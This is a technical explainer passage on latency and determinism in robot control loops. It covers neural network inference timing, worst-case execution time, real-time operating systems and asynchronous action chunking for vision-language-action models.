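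Even so, these limits are tens or hundreds of times longer than the cycle of a 1 kHz loop, so keeping a tall body upright does not in itself require millisecond control. People react far more slowly than robots, yet skilled people can reliably balance a stick on a fingertip. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for the nervous system's delay in this task.

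### How prediction makes up for delay

The pendulum bound applies to PD control, which reacts to old measurements more or less as they are. A controller with a good model of the machine can tolerate more delay if the length of the delay is known. It takes the old measurement, adds the effect of the commands it has sent since, and responds to that estimate of the present state.

Learned controllers can pick up this skill in training. The Google researchers trained table tennis controllers in simulation with different amounts of delay and tested them on the real robot, scoring one point for touching the ball and another for landing it on the far side. Controllers trained with the delay measured on the hardware averaged 1.83 out of 2, and those trained with half that delay averaged 1.33. Those trained with no delay, 20% of the measured delay or 150% of it did very poorly. Each controller had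 learned to aim for where the ball would be after the delay it was trained with.

Sony AI took the same approach with Ace. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team measured each joint's response, including its delay, and built it into the simulator used to train the controller. The robot beat eight of the nine professionals it played in spring 2026. Prediction works well here because a ball in flight follows known physics. It cannot help with a shove from a passer-by until the sensors register the shove, so the delay still limits how hard a push a robot can withstand.

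### Stiff joints and hard contact

Millisecond deadlines come mostly from stiffness. A robot that holds its joints firmly in place behaves like a mass on a strong spring, with a natural frequency of

f = (1/2π)·√(K/m)

where K is the stiffness and m the mass. Making the joint four times as stiff doubles this frequency. The crossover frequency rises with it, and the delay the loop can tolerate falls by half.

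Zhao, Paine and colleagues (2015), in *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers*, analysed a PD controller of this kind. If one ignores friction and filtering, a joint tuned by their rule to a natural frequency of 10 Hz has a crossover frequency of about 21 Hz and a phase margin of 76 degrees. In their simulations, actuators began to oscillate when the margin dropped below 50 degrees. That leaves 26 degrees for delay, so at 21 Hz, sensing, transport, computation and actuation can take a total of 3.5 milliseconds. Doubling the natural frequency would reduce that total to under 2 milliseconds.

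Zhao and colleagues found that delay in the controller's damping, the part of the command that opposes velocity, does much more harm than delay in its stiffness, the part that opposes displacement. In their simplified calculation, the damping term is about four times as large as the stiffness term at crossover, so its lag largely determines the result. They therefore put the damping in the joint's own electronics, where delays are short, and left the stiffness to a slower central computer. Tests on a single actuator and on a wheeled base confirmed that this arrangement let the robot be stiffer without becoming unstable.

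Many robots with learned controllers, including the arms in *ENPIRE*, use a related division of labour, in which a slow network sets targets for a faster PD loop. The network's delay limits how soon the robot can change its targets, but the stability of each joint depends on the PD loop. A slow network can therefore direct a stiff arm, as long as a faster loop controls the stiffness.

Contact with a hard object shortens the deadline further. Suppose a hand moving at 10 centimetres a second touches a table, and the arm and table together resist with 50 newtons for each millimetre the hand presses in. After 1 millisecond the force is 5 newtons. After 10 milliseconds the hand has pressed in 1 millimetre and the force is 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram object. The table also adds its stiffness to the joint's, so a loop that is stable in free air can start to chatter when the hand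 touches something. Designers can avoid part of the problem with soft fingertips or springs in the joints, which limit the force until the controller responds but reduce precision somewhat.

### What size of network fits

A simple network performs one multiplication and one addition per weight each time it runs. A network with 10 million weights running at 1 kHz therefore performs 20 billion operations a second. If each weight takes 16 bits (2 bytes) and the processor fetches every weight from memory on each run, it reads 20 gigabytes a second.

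These numbers are modest for a current robot computer. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor at 258 trillion 16-bit operations and 273 gigabytes of memory reads a second. Running the 10-million-weight network 1,000 times a second would use less than 0.01% of that arithmetic capacity and about 7% of the memory bandwidth, and each read of its weights would take 0.07 milliseconds. Figure runs the learned balance component of its humanoid at the same rate.

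Memory is the tighter limit because a network that handles one observation at a time uses each weight once and then needs the next. The processor spends most of its time waiting for weights. Dividing the memory speed by the control rate gives the largest network that could run in every cycle, if reading weights took the entire cycle:

| Control rate | Time for one cycle | Largest network at 16 bits |
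|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 ms | 140 million weights |
| 200 Hz | 5 ms | 680 million weights |
| 50 Hz | 20 ms | 2.7 billion weights |
| 10 Hz | 100 ms | 14 billion weights |

A real design must stay well below these limits because sensing, transport and actuation also take time. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 raises the limits fourfold, with some loss of accuracy.

A model with 4 billion weights has to read about 8 gigabytes for each pass, which takes at least 29 milliseconds at 273 gigabytes a second. Actual calls take longer. On the Jetson, π0.5, which has 4.14 billion weights, took 318 milliseconds before Xu and colleagues optimised it and 44 milliseconds afterwards, with most of its weights compressed.

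A model's minimum delay grows in proportion to the number of passes it needs for one answer. VLA-0, which has 3.75 billion weights, outputs its actions as 208 tokens and runs once for each token. Reading the weights 208 times should take 5.7 seconds, and Xu and colleagues measured 6.3 seconds for the whole call. Across the models they tested, the number of weights explained at most 15% of the variation in speed, because the number of passes mattered more.

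MPC can need more time per cycle than a small network, which does its hard computation in advance, during training. *High Speed Robotic Table Tennis Swinging Using Lightweight Hardware* (2025) describes an arm that uses MPC, whose computers take 0.5 to 7 milliseconds to predict the ball's path and another 4.5 to 6.5 to optimise the swing. Most of Google's table tennis controllers had about 1,000 weights and ran at 100 Hz, while one with 13 million weights ran at 60 Hz. Even the larger one would need only about a tenth of a millisecond to read its weights on the Jetson. If speed had been the obstacle in the joint and balance loops, it should have held back MPC more than small networks.

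The third premise is wrong about the speed of small networks, which can meet the deadlines of joint control with time to spare, at least on average. This arithmetic doesn't refute the premise's other claim, that nobody can show these networks always meet the deadlines, because an average or minimum time doesn't show how long the slowest cycle takes.

The claim that models with billions of weights are too slow holds for the fastest loops. Even with 4-bit weights, a 4-billion-weight model would need over 7 milliseconds per pass on this hardware, so it cannot run in every cycle of a 1 kHz joint loop. In slower loops, whether the model is fast enough depends on the task. Suppose the optimised π0.5 ran continuously, with a new answer every 44 milliseconds, on a robot with the camera and motor delays that Wu and colleagues measured. The total delay, including the half period, would be about 130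 milliseconds. That is far too long for stiff contact and leaves almost no margin for balancing a 1-metre pendulum, but it is acceptable for moving a cup to a shelf if the cup stays still.

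## What determinism means and whether neural networks have it

Engineers who keep neural networks out of control loops often say that the networks are not deterministic. "Deterministic" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a controller can be deterministic in one sense but not another.

*Bounded time* means the computation always finishes within a known limit, which is all a hard deadline requires. *Repeatable output*, Kay's definition, means the same input always produces the same command. *Predictable behaviour* means engineers can tell roughly what the controller will do in situations they have never tested.

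| Controller | Bounded time | Repeatable output | Predictable on untested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop | Yes | Yes, for the same history of errors | Yes, while the machine behaves roughly as the equations assume |
| MPC solver | Only with a limit on its steps | Yes, unless a time limit cuts it short | Largely, if its model is accurate |
| Small feedforward network | Yes | Yes, with the same software and hardware | Not without further proof |
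| Model that writes actions token by token | Only with a limit on tokens | Only if it always takes the most probable token | No |
| Model that samples actions from noise | Yes, with a fixed number of passes | Only with the same noise | No |

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each a set of weighted sums followed by a simple function, so it performs the same operations whether the robot is standing still or falling over. An MPC solver instead searches for a good plan in steps, and it may need more of them in a hard situation than in an easy one. If engineers cut off the search at a time limit, variations in the computer's timing can also change the command, because they change how many steps the computer completes.

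One common kind of VLA generates tokens, and it can give the same output for the same input every time but take longer for one scene than for another. The other common kind, which includes π0, starts from different random noise on each call, so its movements vary slightly, but it does the same amount of computation every time. This makes it better suited to deadlines than one might expect from its randomness.

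Predictable behaviour is harder to establish than good timing. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained tiny networks to fly a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. They accepted a controller only if simulated flights showed, with 99% confidence, that it would fail in at most 1% of the simulated conditions. One design, which added a network's corrections to a classical controller, passed at every network size. On the real drone, the best controller of this design crashed at both control rates tested. They blame the classical part, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone. A network flying without a classical controller completed the course. Classical control is predictable only as far as its model is accurate. Proving how a network will behave is mainly a problem for certification.

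### Worst-case execution time

To show that a controller meets a hard deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the computation can take on given hardware. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) defines it as the maximum execution time over every possible input and every starting state of the processor. The starting state matters because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, and the same instruction takes longer if its data must be fetched from main memory instead.

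Engineers usually find the bound in one of two ways. In static analysis, software uses a model of the processor to work out the longest path through the program. The resulting bound is guaranteed if the model is accurate, but it can be far longer than the program ever takes. Engineers can also run the program many times and record the slowest run. This gives real times, but an untested input might take longer.

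Arnström and colleagues found a way to get an exact answer for one family of MPC solvers. These solvers first guess which limits, such as the maximum motor force, will restrict the best plan. They solve the resulting equations, add or remove one limit, and repeat until the plan is optimal. For an MPC controller that balances a pole on a cart, the method sorted all possible inputs into 89,149 groups, where every input in a group leads to the same steps. Timing one input from each group was then enough.

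The slowest took 136,809 clock cycles, or about 1.6 milliseconds on an 84 MHz microcontroller. A leading commercial static analyser gave an upper bound of 5.7 million cycles, or 68 milliseconds. An engineer who relied on that bound would have rejected a controller that was fast enough for a 500 Hz loop. Planning 14 steps ahead instead of 10 more than doubled the true worst-case time and raised the number of groups to 1.5 million.

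The method covers only linear MPC, which models the machine with linear equations. Nonlinear models describe fast-moving arms and legs better, but *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) says time bounds for nonlinear MPC are difficult to certify in advance. Engineers still use MPC on fast machines, including Boston Dynamics' Spot, which runs several MPC calculations in parallel.

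A small feedforward network is much easier to analyse because its program has only one path. Cao and colleagues converted 40 networks into plain C code and ran them on a 128 MHz microcontroller. Each network took between 10 and 259 microseconds, depending on its size, with a standard deviation over 1,000 runs of under 24 nanoseconds, or about three clock cycles. A standard deviation doesn't establish the worst case, but a simple chip running branch-free code has few sources of long delays.

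*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) guarantees that its network for a model racing car finishes within 82.83 milliseconds, under the deadline of 100. The network runs on Patmos, a processor designed to make timing analysis possible, and uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled whole numbers. With floating-point arithmetic, the analysis was too inaccurate to guarantee the deadline.

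Engineers can therefore show that small neural networks on simple processors meet their deadlines, and they can do so more easily than for MPC.

### Networks trained to imitate MPC

Some engineers use neural networks to meet real-time deadlines. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks that approximate MPC to save computing time. Engineers solve the MPC problem in advance for a large number of situations, then train a network to reproduce the answers. The machine itself runs only the network. Researchers were already trying this in 1995.

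In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a power tool that tightens bolts with up to 40 blows a second. The tool's controller must set the motor's torque every millisecond. They trained a network with five layers of 50 neurons on 1.5 million solved examples and timed both methods on a desktop processor.

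| Method | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| MPC solver | 115.9 ms | 326 ms |
| Network imitating it | 0.24 ms | 1.64 ms |

The network was nearly 500 times faster on average than the general-purpose solver Benazet and colleagues used, though a specialised solver would probably have narrowed the gap. The network's slowest run still missed the 1-millisecond deadline. The network does the same calculation every time, so the delay probably came from the desktop computer. On the test rig, a microcontroller ran the network and the rest of the control software at 1 kHz.

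The network is faster than MPC but somewhat less accurate. It stayed within 2% of the MPC answer throughout 98% of 35,000 simulated runs. MPC also checks the machine's limits every time it computes a plan, whereas a network has only learned from examples that respect them. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) adds a correction to the network's output. The corrected controller breaks the limits much less than the network alone and is still over a hundred times faster than the solver on average. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves a bound on the network's error, and none of 16,000 test evaluations exceeded it. That controller issues a command only every 30 seconds, so the result shows more about accuracy than about fast control.

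### Operating systems and shared memory

Much of the jitter in robots comes from the computer system that runs the controller. General-purpose operating systems such as Linux share the processor among many programs and are designed to maximize the total work done. A real-time operating system, such as Zephyr, which Cao and colleagues used, is designed to start the most urgent task within a known time. PREEMPT_RT is a set of changes to Linux that lets an urgent program interrupt most of the operating system's own work.

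In *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux*, Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues (2026) ran a drone's 250 Hz balance loop alongside heavy calculation and memory traffic on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They recorded how late each cycle of the loop started.

| Operating system and priority of the control task | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
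| Standard Linux, highest ordinary priority | 137 µs | 9,424 µs |
| PREEMPT_RT, highest ordinary priority | 111 µs | 4,351 µs |
| Standard Linux, highest real-time priority | 49 µs | 1,848 µs |
| PREEMPT_RT, highest real-time priority | 31 µs | 224 µs |

The longest delay in the first row is more than two full 4-millisecond cycles, although the mean delays all seem harmless in a cycle of that length. PREEMPT_RT helps mainly when the engineer also gives the control task real-time priority. Standard Linux wakes the task through a part of the operating system that may itself have to wait, while PREEMPT_RT wakes the task directly.

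With both measures in place, the longest delay was 224 microseconds, well below the 3.5 milliseconds that a stiff joint can tolerate. However, each test lasted only 40 seconds and left out the delays of real sensors and motors, so the worst possible delay may be longer. *Towards a RISC-V Open Platform for Next-generation Automotive ECUs* (2023) reports a similar result from a five-minute test on a Linux system with ROS 2 installed, in which PREEMPT_RT reduced the longest delay from 13.4 milliseconds to 159 microseconds.

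Giacomossi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining jitter to shared memory. Even if a control task has a processor core to itself, programs on other cores can push its data out of the shared cache and compete with it for main memory. A neural network that only recognises objects can therefore disturb the timing of a classical joint-control loop on the same chip.

In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of interference on an industrial arm with a 1 kHz control loop. While the arm's controller shared its chip with perception software, cycle length had a standard deviation of 12.6 microseconds and differed from normal by up to 321.5 microseconds. When they gave the controller its own cores and memory, these figures fell to 1.95 and 32.8 microseconds. The interference used up some of the safety margin, but the arm did not miss a cycle in either ten-minute test.

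Middleware also adds delay. ROS 2 carries messages between the programs that make up a robot's software, and each message may wait in a queue until the receiving program can handle it. If one thread handles both camera images and joint readings, a joint reading can wait behind a slow image. The delay depends on how developers arrange the programs, so no single figure applies to every ROS 2 system. Developers often avoid the problem by running the fast joint loop in its own thread, outside the message system.

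### Graphics processors

Large networks usually run on a graphics processor, or GPU, which performs thousands of calculations in parallel. A GPU's timing can be very regular when it has only one job. Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020), in *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*, ran an image-recognition network 11 million times on a data-centre GPU, and 99.99% of the runs took at most 0.03% longer than the median. The remaining runs still matter for a hard deadline, because one run in 10,000 occurs every 200 seconds in a 50 Hz loop. When several requests ran at once, the GPU processed up to 25% more of them, but the slowest took about 100 times longer. Nvidia does not publish the rules its GPUs use to divide resources between jobs.

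The CPU can also delay a GPU, because it normally has to start each run and collect the result. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested five image networks on a workstation busy with unrelated work. They used PREEMPT_RT and reserved a core for the program that started the networks. One network had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds but a worst case of about 99 milliseconds. The other four varied by 1 to 2 milliseconds between their fastest and slowest runs.

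Sinha and colleagues reduced the gap to between 9 and 86 microseconds for all five networks by letting the GPU check for new data and start each run itself. They work at Nvidia, which supplies the software for this method. The benefit was smaller in other tests. In a 1 kHz loop with a light calculation, the gap fell only from 239 to 189 microseconds. On Nvidia's embedded IGX Thor computer, the conventional method did about as well on that calculation if the processor constantly checked for the result, although this keeps a core busy.

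Neither method produces a guaranteed worst case. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), a paper on aviation software, reports a network that averaged 24.3 milliseconds over only ten runs on an Nvidia GPU but took 54.0 in the slowest. The network's code had no branches that depended on the input, so the variation came from the hardware. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee a worst-case execution time on these GPUs because their inner workings are secret.

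So the premise that nobody can prove large networks meet their deadlines is strictly correct. But nobody can prove it for a PID loop on a busy Linux computer either, since the 224 microseconds in the Raspberry Pi test is also only a measurement. Moving a network to an ordinary processor doesn't necessarily make its timing predictable. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), a network on the ordinary processor of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer, took about 80 to 250 milliseconds.

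### Rounding and reasoning

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In 16-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two ones together first makes the total 2,050. A GPU splits long sums among many units, and some programs combine the parts in whatever order they finish, so the last digits can differ between runs. Engineers can choose routines that add in a fixed order, but these are usually slower.

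The differences are usually tiny and don't affect whether the answer arrives on time, but they matter when a command is close to a threshold. Xu and colleagues found that compiling π0.5 to make it faster changed its actions slightly and could switch a gripper command between open and closed. Compilation also made some of the arithmetic less precise, so the order of operations was not the only possible cause. Engineers therefore need to test the exact version that will run on the robot.

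Variable-length reasoning does affect timing, and a better operating system cannot correct this. Some VLAs write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and a complicated scene may lead to a longer one. On the Jetson AGX Thor, Xu and colleagues measured 20 to 52 milliseconds per token, so ten extra tokens delay the action by 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. In four of the configurations they tested, the number of tokens varied with the scene, and latency varied by 12% to 122% over 24 images from a single task.

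### How engineers keep a network on schedule

The most common remedy is to give the fast loop its own processor. Many drones use a microcontroller for balance and a larger computer for vision, and Giacomossi and colleagues cite typical worst-case jitter of 10 to 20 microseconds for the microcontroller. Reserving one core of a larger processor is cheaper. *LITHE* (2026) describes a 1 kHz controller on ordinary Linux that has a core to itself and checks the clock continuously instead of sleeping between cycles. Its start times varied by less than 3.11 microseconds. When a compiler on another core competed for memory, the longest time recorded was 57.6 microseconds, far below the 1-millisecond deadline.

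Engineers can also compile the network into a fixed program and allocate all its memory in advance. This removes the delays of an interpreter such as Python's, but the program still has to share main memory, which can delay it. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) addresses this with a custom chip on which the compiler schedules every transfer to and from main memory. Such predictable chips are much slower than GPUs, which are designed for good average speed.

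For large models, the simplest approach is to fix the length of the computation. Developers can limit the number of tokens, leave out written reasoning, or use a model that refines noise in a set number of passes. They can also have the model produce an action chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot carries out during the next call.

Finally, engineers decide what the robot does if the answer is late. It can repeat the last command, follow the rest of an earlier plan, or stop. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, the control software checks each plan from the network before using it. If a plan fails the check, the machine continues with the last safe plan, which ends with a simple classical controller. The machine could use the same fallback when a plan arrives late.

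Yen and colleagues put the decision to stop in a separate part of the chip. The arm's controller sends that part a regular signal, and if the signal stops, it can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes. A person must confirm before the arm starts again. Stopping works for an arm on a bench, but a flying or walking robot needs a fallback that can keep it upright. That fallback has to meet the hard deadline even if the network misses it.

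## How large models are fitted into fast control loops

A vision-language-action model (VLA) cannot compute a new command in every cycle of a 1 kHz joint loop, even on hardware far more powerful than a robot can carry. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) estimates the best possible speed of π0, a fairly small VLA, on several chips. On a B100, a data-centre chip, one call would take 3.2 milliseconds at best, more than three cycles of the loop.

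Engineers therefore leave the fast loop to a joint controller and have the VLA supply its targets. π0 produces a chunk of 50 actions in one call. At 50 Hz, the chunk lasts one second, and a 1 kHz joint controller runs 20 cycles per action. Some robots add a layer between the two, as in Figure's Helix 02, which has three learned components. The joint controller keeps the joints stable, but the next chunk must still arrive before the current one runs out, and it should not be based on outdated information.

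### How long one call takes

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open VLAs on two computers small enough for a robot, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. They ran one model with two ways of generating actions, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration processed the same camera images and instruction from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. With the developers' own software and no optional speed-ups, a call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds on the Jetson and from 114 milliseconds to 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer.

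| Configuration | Weights | Time for one call on the Jetson | Actions per call | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 77 ms | 30 | 2.6 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | 250 ms | 8 | 31 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | 405 ms | 50 | 8.1 ms |
| MolmoAct2, refining noise | 5.4 billion | 553 ms | 10 | 55 ms |
| MolmoAct2, writing tokens | 5.4 billion | 1,275 ms | 10 | 128 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | 6,293 ms | 8 | 787 ms |

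LIBERO's controller runs at 20 Hz, so it needs an action every 50 milliseconds. None of the models ran that quickly, but a single call can produce several actions. Xu and colleagues count a configuration as keeping up if it averages less than 50 milliseconds per action. By that measure, 10 of the 19 configurations kept up on the Jetson and 9 on the AMD computer. π0.5 passes easily because each call produces enough actions for 2.5 seconds.

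This test measures throughput, so a robot can pass it and still react slowly. It also overstates the throughput of models that discard part of each chunk. GR00T N1.7 normally executes 8 of its 16 actions before the next call, and VLA-0 executes one of its 8.

Latency again depends more on the number of passes than on the number of weights, which accounts for at most 15% of the variation. OpenVLA-OFT has twice as many weights as VLA-0 but is 25 times faster, because it produces all its actions in one pass. The two MolmoAct2 configurations have the same weights, but the one that generates tokens takes 2.3 times as long as the other.

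Better software can shorten a call considerably. Xu and colleagues sped up two models in three stages. They compiled each model, moved it to software that merges many small GPU operations into larger ones, and stored its weights with fewer bits. On the Jetson, this made π0.5 7.2 times faster and cut GR00T N1.7 from 119 to 46 milliseconds. Merged operations with 4-bit weights gave the largest gain, 2.6 to 2.9 times over compilation alone, but the software supports only these two of the 18 models, and only on the Jetson. None of the stages speeds up image preparation, which runs on the CPU, so its share of a GR00T N1.7 call grew from 12% to 39%.

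Published latencies for π0.5 on the same desktop graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, also differ widely. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 milliseconds, *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 80, and *RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 273. The set-ups differ, and Tang and colleagues used a single camera image and compiled the model. Even so, an eightfold difference on the same card suggests that many reported latencies are due more to unfinished engineering than to a limit of the model.

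Another approach is to design the model and the chip together. In its *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), the chip maker Huixi Technology describes a VLA about the size of π0.5 that takes about 86 milliseconds a call (11.69 calls a second) on Huixi's own robot chip. Huixi measured 858 milliseconds a call for π0.5 on an older Jetson.

### On the robot, nearby or in the cloud

A robot can also send its images to a bigger computer. Jiang and colleagues estimated how long π0 would take to run in different places. For each operation in the model, they used either the time for the arithmetic or the time for moving the data through memory, whichever was longer. They then added the time on the network.

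| Where π0 runs | Chip and connection | Estimated latency |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | Jetson Thor | 52.6 ms |
| Nearby server | B100, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| Nearby server | B100, 5G | 27.8 ms |
| Nearby server | B100, 4G | 73.0 ms |
| Cloud | B100, wired, fast connection | 23.4 ms |
| Cloud | B100, 4G, slow connection | 273.4 ms |

Running the model on a server is faster than running it on the robot's own computer unless the connection is poor. Splitting the model between the two is usually the worst choice, because the server processes the images and language and must then send its intermediate results to the robot, which generates the actions. Sending those results takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G.

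These estimates are best cases. When Jiang and colleagues tested them against carefully optimised software on an RTX 4090, the software reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. The estimates also leave out cameras and motors and assume a constant network delay. Wireless links sometimes stall, so a robot that depends on a server needs a fallback for late answers.

### Pausing between chunks

The simplest way to use action chunks is synchronous execution, in which the robot stops while the model computes. Suppose π0 runs on a Jetson Thor at Jiang and colleagues' estimated speed, and the robot carries out 25 actions from each chunk at 50 Hz. The arm alternates between moving for 500 milliseconds and stopping for 53. With π0.5 and its unoptimised software, each stop would last about 400 milliseconds.

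The pauses can cause errors as well as delays. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that synchronous execution of π0 on a Franka arm often led to dropped objects and inaccurate positioning.

It also makes the robot slow to react. If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes an image, the model finishes its call with the old image (53 milliseconds), the arm carries out all 25 actions (500) and the model computes again (53). The arm starts moving towards the cup's new position about 605 milliseconds after the cup moved. Using fewer actions from each chunk shortens this delay but adds pauses. With one action per call, the arm would move for only 20 of every 73 milliseconds.

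### Computing while the robot moves

In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Researchers measure the resulting delay in control steps:

d = ⌊latency / control period⌋

The control period is the time for one cycle of the loop that uses the actions, and the brackets mean rounding down. For π0 on the Jetson, 52.6 divided by 20 is 2.63, so d is 2.

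| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The camera takes an image and the model starts computing |
| 20 ms | The robot executes an action from the old chunk |
| 40 ms | The robot executes another action from the old chunk |
| 52.6 ms | The new chunk arrives; its first two actions were meant for 20 and 40 ms |
| 60 ms | The robot skips those two and executes the third |

The arm keeps moving through the old chunk while the model computes a new one. If the robot requests the new chunk when it still has 25 actions left, the model has 500 milliseconds before they run out, so this call could take nine times as long as usual without interrupting the motion. The VLA therefore does not need the guaranteed millisecond timing of the joint loop. The third premise of the timing argument, that learned models cannot meet the deadlines of robot control, is much weaker here because engineers have given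 the large model a much looser deadline. The actions may still be wrong by then if the cup has moved.

Asynchronous execution shortens reaction time less than one might expect. An event can happen at any moment between two calls, so Lu and colleagues calculate an average reaction time. If L is the latency and D is the time spent executing actions from one chunk, the average is 1.5L + 0.5D with pauses and L + 0.5D without them. For π0 in this example, the averages are 329 and 303 milliseconds.

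The larger gain comes from calling the model more often, which is now possible without making the robot pause. If the robot starts a new call every 60 milliseconds, the average reaction time falls to about 83 milliseconds. Tang and colleagues report that asynchronous execution cut the worst-case reaction time of π0.5 on a data-centre chip from 546 to 46 milliseconds. But they compared a robot that pauses after every 25 actions with one that calls the model continuously, so most of the improvement comes from the more frequent calls.

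These reaction times exclude camera and motor delays, which Wu and colleagues measured at 66 milliseconds on a clothes-folding robot. On Wang and colleagues' Franka arm, the model took 76 to 80 milliseconds, the local network 34 to 40, and data handling another 10 to 20. They report a total of 122 to 140 milliseconds. At their control rate of 15 Hz, the formula gives a d of 1 or 2, but they report 2 or 3, as rounding up would give. The same d in two papers may therefore represent different delays.

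### Old images and sudden jumps

Switching to each new chunk as soon as it arrives, which researchers call the naive method, causes two problems. The first is that the model planned from an old observation. The planned movement starts where the arm was at time zero, but by the time it takes effect, the arm has moved and perhaps the cup has too.

The other problem is that consecutive chunks may not fit together. If a bottle stands between the hand and the cup, the model might plan to pass it on the left in one call and on the right in the next. Both plans are good, but a robot that switches between them halfway will jerk sideways or hit the bottle. This can also happen after a pause, but Wang and colleagues explain that the delay makes it worse.

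Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describes and compares four remedies.

**Real-time chunking at inference.** This method, from Black and colleagues, makes each new chunk continue the old one and is applied at inference, when the trained model is run. While the model computes, the robot executes d actions already chosen in the old chunk. The software treats these actions as fixed and has the model fill in the rest of the new chunk, much as image software fills in the missing part of a photograph. Each time the model refines its noisy draft, the software measures how far the beginning of the draft is from the fixed actions and adjusts the whole draft to reduce the difference.

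The method needs no retraining, but it adds to the delay it is meant to correct, because each refining pass needs about three times as much computation. Agouzoul found that the method lengthened a call to SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 405 to 470 milliseconds on an older graphics card. Tang and colleagues found that it doubled the latency of π0.5, which is much better optimised, from 23 to 48 milliseconds.

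A later version of real-time chunking moves this work into training. Developers give the model the correct first actions of a chunk without any noise and score it only on the actions that follow. They vary the number of given actions at random so that the model learns to handle delays of different lengths. On the robot, the software supplies the actions already fixed. Agouzoul measured no extra latency.

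VLASH, a method from Tang and colleagues, corrects the model's information about the robot's own position. If the hand is at position s and will make two more small movements, a₁ and a₂, before the new chunk takes over, the software gives the model s + a₁ + a₂ as the hand's position, along with the old image. Existing VLAs tend to rely on the image and neglect the position reading, so Tang and colleagues trained the model by pairing the same image with several later positions and the correct actions from each. VLASH adds no computation on the robot, but it cannot correct for changes in the scene since the image was taken, such as somebody moving a cup.

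**Per-step correction, or A2C2,** adds a second, much smaller network that runs at every control step. This network takes the latest observation, the action planned for that moment and a signal for how far the robot is into the chunk, and outputs a small correction to the action. The large model stays unchanged. In Agouzoul's tests the small network had 32 million weights and took 7.3 milliseconds per run, so it could run more than 130 times a second. A2C2 is the only one of the four methods that can respond to a moved cup before the large model's next output arrives.

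### How the methods compare

People who propose a method usually report that it beats the others. Agouzoul proposed none of the four methods and tested them all in simulation with the same software and underlying models. On LIBERO, Agouzoul ran SmolVLA with each method, making ten attempts at each of 40 tasks at every delay. LIBERO's control rate is 20 Hz, so a delay of 20 steps is one second.

| Method | Success with no delay | Success with a delay of 20 steps |
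|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking at inference | about 75% | about 20% |
| Real-time chunking in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, given true future positions | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |

A2C2 performed best at delays of 4 steps (200 milliseconds) or more, and its success rate stayed in the mid-to-high 60s up to 15 steps (750 milliseconds). By 20 steps, the success rate of real-time chunking had fallen by nearly three quarters for the inference version and roughly half for the training version. Agouzoul suggests that the long chunks of 50 actions may have handicapped both versions.

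VLASH's result is too favourable. In LIBERO the position readings and the actions describe different quantities, so the software could not add them together to predict future positions. Agouzoul instead supplied the true future positions from recorded demonstrations, which a real robot would not have, and treats the result as an upper limit. A2C2 also had an advantage, because the simulation always gave its small network a current observation, while real cameras add a delay.

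With 400 attempts per setting, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gap between A2C2 and the best version of VLASH at 20 steps is weak evidence that either method is better. Agouzoul also held the delay constant within each test, although real delays vary from call to call.

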